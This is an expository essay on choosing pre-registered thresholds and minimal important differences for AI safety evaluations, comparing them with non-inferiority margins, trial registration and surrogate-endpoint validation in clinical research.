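# Setting thresholds for meaningful change before AI safety evaluations are run

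## What a threshold in a safety evaluation decides

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, and scores it by a fixed procedure. The result is a number, such as the share of harmful requests that the model answers. A threshold is the value at which action is needed, such as stronger safeguards, a delayed release or another round of tests. Medical researchers have long set such values before a trial begins, but AI developers have been doing so for only a few years. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, dates the first version of its safety policy to September 2023.

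Suppose a developer keeps a list of 500 requests that its models should refuse. The current model complies with 20 of them, and its successor, which is ready for release, complies with 30. Should this increase change anything?

A gap of ten could appear by chance between two equally safe models, because language models give varying answers to the same prompt and a different list of 500 requests would have produced somewhat different counts. We can calculate whether 500 requests are enough to distinguish a real difference from chance.

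A real difference can still be too small to matter. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 responses from six leading models to measure how safety scores change when developers wrap a model in a scaffold, which is software that organises its work. Before collecting the data, Gringras set an equivalence margin of two percentage points, so that a change of up to that size in either direction would not count as meaningful. A scaffold called ReAct lowered scores by 0.8 points. That drop was statistically significant because there were so many responses, but it fell inside the margin, so Gringras treats the two set-ups as equivalent. A scaffold that splits each question into sub-tasks lowered scores by 7.3 points, well outside the margin.

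*ReSI* (2026), a method for repeatedly retraining a model to resist attacks, includes a rule even closer to the invented case. If attacks on a test set succeed less than 5% of the time, the retrained model's rate on that set may rise by at most two percentage points. The invented successor went from 4% to 6%, so it would just pass. It may not deserve to, because the rule treats ten more insulting jokes the same as ten more recipes for nerve agents.

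So it also matters whether the test measures the harm people are worried about. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets two conditions for this. The test prompts must represent what the model will receive in use, and good behaviour on them must carry over to attacks outside the test. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur's remaining condition is that a test have enough statistical power to detect "safety-relevant differences", which assumes that someone has already specified how large a relevant difference is.

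### Capability thresholds, score cutoffs and important differences

People in the field use the word "threshold" loosely, and a lot of confusion comes from that.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, usually described in words, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the developers' wording for cyberattacks. A model can reach OpenAI's High threshold by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's threshold requires enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much better people perform a task with the model than with a stated alternative such as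 internet search.

Neither wording contains a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks another developer down for this. That developer's thresholds depend on "material uplift", which it proposes to measure in studies, but it never states how much uplift is material. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes a separate criticism, that a threshold of this kind describes what a model can do and often neglects outside factors that also determine the risk, such as who the likely attackers are.

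A score cutoff is the test score that an evaluator takes as evidence that a model has or has not reached the capability threshold. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives an example. The capability of concern is expert-level help with laboratory problems. The test is multiple choice, and science undergraduates score 60% on it. Picking the right answer from a list is probably much easier than guiding real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% very likely lacks the capability. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the capability, so the evaluator has to test further.

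Turning a verbal description of a threshold into a number takes judgement, and competent people will do it differently. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), the threshold for the ability to discover software vulnerabilities could be a test score, a count of vulnerabilities found from a given list, or the performance of a high-school student. Some developers start with a number. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how safety frameworks change, reproduces an older text in which a developer's criterion for deployment was a dishonesty rate below 50% on a single benchmark, MASK.

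The minimal important difference, a notion with its origin in clinical research, is the smallest change in a measure that would justify a different decision. It concerns the gap between two results and says nothing about where either of them lies. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for checking whether an AI research agent has really improved on a baseline, has a formula for it:

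lower confidence bound of the gain ≥ δ_min

Here δ_min is the smallest useful gain, chosen in advance. If the rule only required a lower bound above zero, passing would show that the gain was unlikely to be luck. With δ_min as the threshold rather than zero, passing also shows that the gain is big enough to be worth having. In a safety check, the successor would instead pass if the upper bound on its increase in harmful answers stayed below the smallest increase that matters.

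A cutoff can easily miss an important difference or flag an unimportant one. If the cutoff is 25 harmful answers in 500, a model that goes from 24 to 26 crosses it, though a difference of two answers might not reflect any real change. A model that goes from 1 to 20 stays below the cutoff even though it has clearly changed.

### The decisions that depend on them

Capability thresholds and their cutoffs are used to classify a model. Developers set out the rules for this in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link capability thresholds to safeguards. One such framework is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the levels above come from its second version, of April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way. Developers report the test results in a system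 card, a document published with the model that also describes its safeguards. A risk report is published periodically and has a wider scope. Anthropic uses its own to assess how far its AI systems as a whole pose catastrophic risk, given their capabilities and the protections around them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also lists the thresholds the company had changed since the previous report.

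A classification can decide who gets to use a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) rated the model Astra Critical for cybersecurity, and the rating required stronger safeguards. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. In November, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

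The minimal important difference belongs in comparisons between versions, which are a different task from classification and a poor substitute for it. Suppose a developer accepts any successor that is no more than two points worse than the model before it. After five releases, the rate of harmful answers could have risen from 4% to 14% without any model failing the comparison. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) raises the same concern about existing frameworks: many judge a new model against AI systems that are already available, so growing risk comes to look like ordinary progress. An absolute threshold protects against this, as long as nobody adjusts it to match the new models.

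A stated amount of change can also trigger new work. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities. Triggers for repeating evaluations work the same way and raise the same question of how much change is enough.

### Why the number comes before the results

If nobody has chosen a cutoff before the analyst sees the 20 and the 30, the analyst can describe the rise as either two percentage points or fifty per cent. Some of the 30 answers were vague, so perhaps they should count as refusals. Forty of the requests were ambiguous, and excluding them may shrink the gap. A team that had been considering a limit of 5% could settle on 7% instead. Each of these choices is defensible on its own, and even an honest analyst may make the ones that lead to the most convenient result.

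The room for this is large. Gringras lists 29 choices that a researcher could have made differently in the scaffolding study. Asking the same items as open questions instead of multiple choice moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points on three of the benchmarks, a gap that Gringras attributes to the measurement and not to the models. A scoring rule that looked for keywords of refusal would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Next to swings of that size, a two-point rise is at the mercy of whoever picks the method. (A developer that keeps the method constant from one version to the next avoids much of this, which is a good reason to write the method down.)

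The remedy is pre-registration, in which researchers record their hypotheses, measures, analysis and thresholds before they see the data. *Reproducibility* (2025) explains that this keeps predictions separate from explanations made up afterwards, which lead to overconfidence and false positives when they pass for predictions. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) warns that adjusting cutoffs after seeing outcomes introduces selection bias. For the same reason, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* asks experts to agree on capability thresholds during the design phase, so that these are "not debated during evaluation".

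A useful registration covers more than the cutoff. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks for the decision rules and the deviations that the plan allows. The registration should also cover the number of trials, because an evaluator who can add attempts, or stop when the count looks good, can influence the result. Anterola and colleagues describe a model that completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, a result whose exact interval runs from roughly 3% to 56%. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* counts every confirmatory audit that anyone starts, including incomplete ones, against an error budget set in advance. Otherwise, a team could quietly abandon runs that were going badly.

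Developers have a motive to use any leeway they have. McCaslin and colleagues describe safety teams that run and review evaluations under intense time pressure, on aggressive commercial schedules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's stricter safety requirements slow its releases. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, a delay that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic chose that delay, but a cutoff that a model has just missed by one point forces a delay on its developers when they least want one.

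But pre-registration does not make a measure a good one. Gringras registered a set of items as a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, then realised that the items did not test a safety property. Gringras added a proper sycophancy benchmark in an addendum to the registration and kept the old items as a control. That seems the right way to correct a plan, because readers can see the change. In interviews for *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), four machine-learning researchers valued the practice as a check on choosing outcomes and metrics after seeing results, though one conceded that it guarantees nothing unless the researcher intends to honour it. In AI in particular, a developer that knows how its last model scored can also guess roughly how the next one will score and, without breaking any rules, register a cutoff that it expects the model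 to meet easily.

Few developers have got as far as that loophole. Gringras calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

### False alarms and missed dangers

A cutoff can stop a safe model, which is a false alarm, or pass a dangerous one. In the invented case, a cutoff of 25 harmful answers stops the successor and a cutoff of 35 lets it through. Lowering the cutoff catches more dangerous models but also stops more safe ones. No cutoff on a given test eliminates both errors, so whoever sets it chooses how many of each to accept.

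That choice ought to depend on what the errors cost, and Kaur shows how. Let L be the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. Deployment makes sense only if

P(unsafe given the results) × cost of a missed danger ≤ P(safe given the results) × cost of a false alarm

or, put differently, only if the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1 to L. Suppose that a regulator thinks a missed danger is a hundred times worse than a delay and starts from even odds. The test then has to shift those odds by a factor of a hundred.

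Kaur calculates how many independent prompts this takes when a test finds no harmful answers and the task is to distinguish a dangerous rate of harm from one half as high. The number is 915 if the dangerous rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. The need for this testing comes almost entirely from the regulator judging one error to be worse than the other. If the regulator had judged them equally bad, the same rule would have permitted deployment at even odds with no test.

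They are also the least certain part of the calculation. Nobody can look up the value of L, and a developer in a hurry could settle on a small one, so Kaur wants developers to publish it together with the starting odds. A false alarm can also do harm beyond lost revenue. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. Needlessly restricting a model like that would keep it from people who fix such flaws. Still, for harms on the scale that the frameworks describe, it is hard to see how L could be anywhere near 1.

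When missing a danger would do much more harm than a delay, it makes sense to act before the evidence is complete. OpenAI did this with Astra. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability. This was a day after OpenAI reached that conclusion and more than three weeks before it had the evidence to say that the model met the threshold. Anthropic faced a similar problem in February with Claude Opus 4.6 and a threshold for automating AI research. It decided that the model did not meet the threshold, but admitted that ruling the threshold out had become harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

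## How clinical trials set the smallest difference that matters

Many medical outcomes are measured as scores, and a patient whose score for physical function rises from 52 to 57 may not have noticed any change. Cook, Julious and colleagues (2018), in *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, write that researchers cannot assume a difference of a given size matters unless the outcome is death or another serious adverse event. For other outcomes, they have to justify the target difference, which is the difference that the trial must be large enough to detect reliably.

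### Asking patients, measuring spread and asking experts

In an invented example, a questionnaire measures physical function in people with arthritis on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Two hundred patients fill it in before treatment and again three months later.

The anchor-based method compares the score with something easier to understand, usually the patient's rating of their own change. At the second visit, each patient also reports feeling much better, a little better, about the same or worse. Those who feel a little better have gained 9 points on average, and those who feel about the same have gained 2. A researcher could set the minimal important difference at 9 points, or at 7, the difference between the two groups, since patients who feel about the same also gain 2 points.

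The distribution-based method ignores what patients report and uses the spread of the scores. One common version counts a difference only if it exceeds the imprecision of the questionnaire itself. If the standard deviation is 20 points and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.91 (the share of the variation that is not measurement noise), that imprecision is

20 × √(1 − 0.91) = 6 points

Another version uses a fixed fraction of the standard deviation, often half, which is 10 points here. Cook and colleagues list it separately, as the standardised effect size.

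With expert elicitation, the researcher asks ten rheumatologists how much better than the current treatment a new drug would have to be before they switched their patients to it. Their median answer is 12 points, because the new drug requires monthly blood tests.

So the same scale has produced thresholds of 6, 7, 9, 10 and 12 points. The methods give different results because they measure different things. Patients' reports show what people notice, the spread of scores shows which differences the questionnaire can detect, and doctors weigh a benefit against the trouble of switching. The spread also depends on who enrols. In a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 12, half the standard deviation would be 6 points instead of 10, though a 6-point gain would feel the same to each patient as before.

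Anchors have problems too. People misremember how they felt three months ago, and a change in one patient is not the same as a difference between two groups. An average gap of 5 points might mean that everyone gained 5, or that half the patients gained 10 and the rest gained nothing.

Cook and colleagues favour using anchors and expert or patient opinion to find out which differences are important. They advise against the distribution method and treat the standardised effect size as a last resort. This seems right, since the spread of a score doesn't show whether anyone is better off. In the arthritis case, their advice leaves 7, 9 and 12 points as possible targets. The target should matter to at least one group with a stake in the result, such as patients, doctors, regulators or funders, and ideally be realistic. A trial designed to detect a difference of 12 points, when the drug plausibly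 delivers 7, could easily miss a benefit that patients would feel.

Researchers still have a strong reason to choose a larger target difference, because halving it quadruples the number of patients needed. With the usual settings (5% significance, 80% power) and a standard deviation of 20, a trial needs about 88 patients to detect a difference of 12 points and about 350 to detect 6. Judging from published trial reports, Cook and colleagues find that many target differences seem to be chosen for convenience or to fit the research budget. An earlier paper from the same project, *Specifying the target difference in the primary outcome* (2015), says the choice had received "surprisingly little attention". The advice on choosing a target difference is therefore a better model for AI safety evaluations than typical trial practice.

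(There is a way to avoid the choice. Value-of-information analysis, which Cook and colleagues also describe, keeps adding patients for as long as the evidence from one more is worth more than it costs. It needs a price for being wrong, much like Kaur's ratio of costs, and few trials use it.)

### How much worse a new drug may be

When an effective drug already exists for a disease that kills or causes permanent damage, it is usually unethical to give patients a placebo. The trial instead compares the new drug with the established one, and the new drug passes if it is worse by no more than a margin chosen in advance. This is a non-inferiority trial, a one-sided version of the equivalence test that Gringras ran on AI models. Researchers usually run one to show that the new drug works at all, meaning that it would have beaten a placebo.

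The basic rule is that the margin cannot exceed the smallest effect that the established drug would reliably have over placebo in the planned trial. With a larger margin, a drug with no effect could pass. The rule comes from guideline E10 of the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines. The FDA, the American drug regulator, issued E10 in 2001. E10 explicitly leaves out how to calculate the margin, and Huitfeldt (2001) called for more work on the methods and for published meta-analyses with the figures that trial designers need.

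FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) fills the gap with a calculation in two steps. The first is to estimate the established drug's effect conservatively. Say that in past trials the standard arthritis drug raised the function score by 8 points more than placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 10. The FDA normally takes the lower end, 6 points, and calls it M1. The second step is to decide how much of that effect patients can afford to lose, which the FDA calls M2 and leaves to clinical judgement. If at least half must be preserved, then

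M2 = 6 − (0.5 × 6) = 3 points

and the new drug passes if

upper confidence bound of (established drug − new drug) < 3

Suppose the new drug scores 1 point worse than the old one. In a large trial, the interval might run from −0.5 to 2.5, and the drug passes. In a smaller trial, it might run from −2 to 4. That rules out a loss of all 6 points, so the drug has some effect, but the trial has not shown that it keeps half of the old drug's effect. In a very small trial, the interval might run from −5 to 7, which does not show that the drug has any effect.

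The 3-point margin is rightly well below the 7 or 9 points that patients notice. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft whose consultation closed in May 2026, separates the margin from the minimal important difference, under which a clinically irrelevant difference should fall. A margin equal to the minimal important difference would allow any loss just short of one that matters.

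The FDA illustrates the method with drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. In pooled trials, streptokinase had cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo, with a lower bound of 2.1. Doctors wanted a newer drug, reteplase, to keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so its trial had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. The trial ruled this out, and the FDA approved reteplase.

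But death rates in the placebo groups had been falling. If streptokinase still prevented the same share of deaths, it was preventing fewer of them, and 2.1 points was no longer a safe estimate of its effect. For later drugs of this type, the FDA therefore switched from differences to ratios. Past trials indicated that alteplase, the comparator for the next drug, reduced the risk of death to at most 0.78 times the risk on placebo, a reduction of 0.22. To keep half of that reduction, the new drug could have a risk of at most 0.89 times the risk on placebo, so its death rate could be at most 0.89 / 0.78 = 1.14 times that of alteplase. The upper limit for this ratio in the trial was 1.104, so the drug passed.

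Researchers assume that the old drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. Whether this holds can depend on the scale they use to measure the effect. A drug that cuts failures from 80% to 60% and one that cuts them from 20% to 15% both reduce failures by a quarter, but the first reduction is 20 percentage points and the second is 5. If researchers apply a 20-point margin from the first setting to the second, they can approve a drug that does nothing. Margins in percentage points have the same weakness in AI evaluations, where a two-point increase matters far more when the rate of harmful answers is 4% than when it is 40%.

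A non-inferiority trial can also mislead by missing a real difference between drugs. If patients forget their pills or staff measure carelessly, a good drug and a bad one will have more similar results. This makes an ordinary trial harder for the company to pass, because it has to show a difference, but it can make a non-inferiority trial easier to pass. The FDA warns that non-inferiority trials may be uninformative for depression, anxiety or pain, because even well-run studies of these conditions often fail to distinguish effective drugs from placebo. The best safeguard, where ethics allow, is to include a placebo group. If the established drug doesn't beat placebo in the trial, the trial could not have caught a bad new drug either. The equivalent in a comparison of two AI models would be to include a model already known to be unsafe.

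Some statisticians prefer to combine the old and new evidence in one calculation, which they call the synthesis method. The FDA's two steps subtract the worst plausible loss from the worst plausible effect, so in the large arthritis trial the new drug is at least 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 points better than placebo. The synthesis method starts from the best estimate, 8 − 1 = 7, and combines the two margins of error:

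7 − √(2² + 1.5²) = 4.5 points

That is more favourable to the drug, and correct if nothing has changed since the old trials. The FDA recommends the two steps partly because their extra caution allows for small changes since then. Another reason to prefer them is that the synthesis method fixes only the fraction of the effect to preserve, so nobody can check before the trial whether the margin in points is a loss patients could tolerate.

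### What the protocol fixes

A margin chosen in advance is of little use if researchers can still choose everything else afterwards. FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), another ICH guideline, calls for them to write a protocol before the trial begins, setting out the important details of the design and the main features of the analysis.

The protocol names the primary endpoint, generally just one, and gives the reason for choosing it. The definition has to be precise. "Mortality" is too vague, because researchers could compare the proportions of patients alive after a year or the whole pattern of survival over time, and the results might differ. If the endpoint is a proxy, such as blood pressure in place of strokes, researchers also need evidence that it predicts the real outcome. Once they know which patients received which drug, the FDA will almost never accept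 a new definition of the endpoint, because it is hard to tell how much bias the change introduces.

The target difference and the sample size follow from the endpoint. Cook and colleagues want the protocol to include every input to the sample size calculation so that a reader can repeat it. For the arthritis trial, the inputs might be a difference of 9 points in function at three months, a standard deviation of 20, 5% significance and 80% power, which give a sample size of 156 patients.

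The analysis plan covers, among other things, how to handle patients who stop taking the drug. Counting all patients in the groups they were assigned to is the cautious choice when the aim is to show a difference. It is not always cautious in a non-inferiority trial, where patients who abandon their treatment can make two drugs look more alike than they are. E9 also calls for researchers to distinguish the analyses that will serve as proof from those that are exploratory. They may search the data for unexpected patterns, but they cannot use a pattern found that way as formal proof that a drug works.

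Stopping rules specify when researchers may look at the accumulating results and which results would justify ending the trial early. Without such rules, a team that tests a useless drug at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points in the trial, and stops at the first statistically significant result, has about a 14% chance of concluding that the drug works.

### Results before and after registration

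Trial protocols can go unpublished, so a 1997 American law created a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. A significant benefit on the primary outcome was found in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) and 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). One trial in each period found harm, and the rest found no significant effect.

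All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered before publication. Registration required investigators to declare their primary outcome. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found significant benefits on some other cardiovascular measure. Kaplan and Irvin argue that almost half of the later trials might have been able to report a success if they had not had to declare a primary outcome.

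Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations for the fall. Tougher comparisons don't seem to be responsible, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Industry funding, which 23 of the 25 later trials had, would if anything push results upwards. A shortage of good new drugs is also an unlikely cause, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that earlier studies had examined. It is harder to dismiss the improvement in ordinary heart care, which leaves a new treatment less to add, or the institute's much greater involvement in designing and running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall.

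The paper's tables give two more reasons for caution. First, by their listed start dates, 12 of the 25 later trials began before 1997, when the registry did not yet exist. They could have registered only after they started, which is a weaker commitment than registering before the first patient enrols. Second, the endpoints changed. About ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, but only about four of the later trials used a primary measure of that kind. This change cannot explain the whole fall in successes, because among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks and other events, about half of the early ones succeeded and only one of the later ones did.

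Low success rates also occur outside this institute. Of the 120 very large trials covered in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024), 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. The study by Kaplan and Irvin suggests that declaring an outcome early removes some false successes, but we cannot determine from it how many.

### Judgement in the margin

The main objection to this approach is that the threshold still depends on someone's opinion. In its comments on the FDA's 2010 draft, EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, called the choice of how much effect to preserve a "subjective and probably in many cases not well-understood decision". It proposed dropping that choice, so that a new drug would only have to meet M1. In the arthritis example, that would raise the permitted loss from 3 points to 6. The FDA kept M2 and, according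 to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, did not redefine it. The European Medicines Agency had already conceded in 2005 that no rule could cover every clinical situation.

Margins set by judgement can be loose. Large cardiovascular trials conventionally require a new drug to preserve at least half the effect of the existing one. The FDA acknowledges that demanding more, even where it might be clinically reasonable, would usually make the trials too large to run. In the 2024 review, 17 of the very large trials had a non-inferiority design, and at least 15 of those succeeded. We would expect this if the margins were loose, but also if companies mostly test drugs that resemble the ones already in use.

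The European Medicines Agency's draft is stricter. The agency rejects choosing an arbitrary margin just because it is achievable, and wants researchers to admit when a trial of feasible size cannot show what they hoped. It also rejects "half the effect" as a clinical justification on its own, since half of a very large benefit may be far too much to lose. The FDA may allow a wider margin for a drug with fewer side effects, but the European draft does not let researchers widen the margin at the planning stage based on advantages they only assume. The European position looks better to copy for safety evaluations, because decision-makers need to know when a test is too small to rule out a worrying change, and a wider margin would hide that.

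Even so, a stated judgement can be challenged before anyone knows whom it favours. If the arthritis protocol gives a margin of 3 points and the reasons for it, a patient group can answer that its members would feel the loss of 2, and a statistician can point out that the old trials enrolled healthier people. They can also check the margin against M1, the effect in the old data, which it cannot exceed whatever clinicians think. Once the results are in, the same complaints look like attempts to block the drug.

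But this works only if someone outside the company sees the margin in time and can reject it. A drug company needs the regulator's approval, so it has good reason to agree on the margin with the regulator before the trial. An AI developer that first reveals its margin in a system card can no longer adjust it as freely, but outsiders can object only after the model is released.

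## When a change in a proxy measure predicts a change in the outcome

A well-chosen margin protects no one if researchers apply it to the wrong measure. Many trials do not measure the outcome patients care about, because it is rare or takes years to appear. They instead measure a surrogate endpoint, a substitute that is quicker or safer to observe. Blood pressure can stand in for strokes, and tumour growth for death from cancer. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials have a surrogate as their primary outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

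AI developers rely on surrogates too. They test whether a model can answer questions about viruses because they cannot wait to see whether it helps someone start an epidemic. A change in the test score matters only if it predicts a change in that risk. A similar prediction in medicine was once badly wrong.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the official trial record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 8 to 15% of patients who recovered from a heart attack died within a year, and about half of these deaths were sudden. Doctors presumed the usual cause was an irregular heart rhythm. They also knew that survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it was natural to expect them to save lives.

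The FDA had approved two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, for dangerous arrhythmias and for milder ones that caused symptoms, but many doctors also prescribed them to suppress harmless extra beats without waiting for proof of benefit. By April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other, according to the manufacturers' estimate in Maloney's *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989).

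The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had begun with a pilot study of 500 patients, which was too small to show whether the drugs affected deaths. The full trial started in June 1987. Each patient first took one of three drugs, and the trial then randomly assigned only those whose extra beats the drug suppressed to stay on it or receive a placebo. Of the 2,309 patients who had joined by the end of March 1989, 1,727 (75%) reached this second stage. This design favoured the drugs because it excluded everyone in whom they had failed to improve the surrogate.

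Even so, more patients died on encainide and flecainide than on placebo. In *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died after an average of ten months (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The risk of arrhythmic death or non-fatal cardiac arrest, the events the drugs were supposed to prevent, was 3.6 times as high. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

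The investigators continued with the third drug, moricizine, but in 1991 they stopped that part early too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

Extra beats predicted death, and so did a poor response to treatment. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about a third fewer arrhythmic deaths than those whose beats were hard to suppress, even after adjustment for age and heart function. This was probably because hearts that respond well are healthier to begin with, but a doctor who saw only treated patients could easily have credited the drug. Only comparison with the placebo group could show that the same patients would have done better without treatment. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) points out that earlier company data on more than 3,000 patients had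 given no sign of the harm.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines the surrogate paradox as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

### Testing whether a surrogate works

In the year the arrhythmia results came out, the statistician Ross Prentice published criteria for a valid surrogate. The surrogate must affect the outcome, and the treatment must change the outcome by changing the surrogate. The relationship between surrogate and outcome must also be the same with or without the treatment. If blood pressure met these criteria as a surrogate for strokes, two otherwise similar patients with the same blood pressure would have the same risk of a stroke, whichever drug they took. Extra heartbeats fell far short of these criteria as a surrogate for death,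 because the arrhythmia drugs made death more likely in patients whose extra beats they had suppressed.

Few surrogates could meet this standard, since almost every drug has more than one effect. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it "very high, and probably unrealistic". It is also hard to test, because a small trial may have too little data to detect an effect of the drug that the surrogate doesn't capture.

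A less strict approach estimates the proportion of the treatment's effect that passes through the surrogate. If a drug prevents ten strokes per 1,000 patients, and six of those are prevented because it lowers blood pressure, the proportion is 60%. *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis* (Le Coent, Legrand and Rondeau, 2025) explains that estimating this proportion usually requires strong assumptions about cause and effect, and that researchers often have data from only one trial.

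Trial-level validation uses many trials. As *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* explains, each trial becomes a single point on a plot of the treatment's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the outcome. Researchers then fit a line through the points and measure how closely the points follow it. Patient-level evidence might show that people with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes, but a decision about a new drug depends on trial-level evidence, such as a finding that drugs which lower blood pressure more also prevent more strokes.

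There is evidence that a change in blood pressure predicts a change in health outcomes. A meta-analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants found that the risk of strokes, heart failure and death fell in proportion to the reduction in blood pressure. But Manyara and colleagues note that the benefits differed between classes of drug, and that the result may not apply to renal denervation, a procedure that lowers blood pressure without drugs by disabling nerves near the kidneys.

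*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* observes that candidate surrogates usually predict the outcome in individual patients, but that a treatment's effect on the surrogate more rarely predicts its effect on the outcome across trials. This may be because the treatment also affects the outcome directly, or because some other factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome. Doctors may also change a patient's treatment because of the surrogate. For instance, they may switch a patient to another drug when a tumour grows, which makes any difference in survival between the trial groups harder to detect.

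*Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis for the predictive value* describes the cutoffs used by IQWiG, Germany's agency for assessing medical treatments. They apply to the correlation between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. IQWiG accepts a surrogate if the lower confidence limit of this correlation is above 0.85, and draws no conclusion from the surrogate if the upper limit is below 0.7. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls such values arbitrary, with some justification. A doctor can't tell from a correlation of 0.8 whether a 5-point fall in blood pressure is enough to predict a better outcome.

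### The surrogate threshold effect

For the many surrogates between its two cutoffs, IQWiG uses the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on a surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the real outcome. The statisticians Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse proposed this measure partly because nobody could say how high a correlation needed to be, according to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*.

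The calculation starts from the line through the past trials:

effect on outcome = a + b × (effect on surrogate) + error

Here b is the benefit that comes with each unit of change in the surrogate. The intercept, a, is the expected effect of a treatment that leaves the surrogate unchanged. The error is a trial's distance from the line, and s is the typical size of that distance.

Suppose a new trial finds an effect of x on the surrogate. The best prediction for the outcome is a + bx, but the new trial could also lie some way off the line. The lower limit of the 95% prediction interval allows for this:

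lower limit = a + bx − t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − m)²/Q)

The number of past trials is n, and m is their average effect on the surrogate. Q is the sum of the squared distances of their effects from m, so it is large when the trials covered a wide range. The multiplier t comes from standard tables and is larger when there are few trials. With a great many trials, t falls to 1.96 and the square root shrinks to about 1, which leaves

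lower limit ≈ a + bx − 1.96s

The threshold is the value of x at which this limit reaches zero:

surrogate threshold effect ≈ (1.96s − a) / b

In an invented example, each 1 mmHg reduction in blood pressure prevents 2 strokes per 1,000 patients, the intercept is zero, and s is 4 strokes. The threshold is then (1.96 × 4) / 2 = 3.9 mmHg. A drug that lowers blood pressure by 3 mmHg should prevent 6 strokes per 1,000, but the prediction interval runs from about −2 to 14, so it may prevent none. At 5 mmHg the interval runs from about 2 to 18, so we can expect some benefit.

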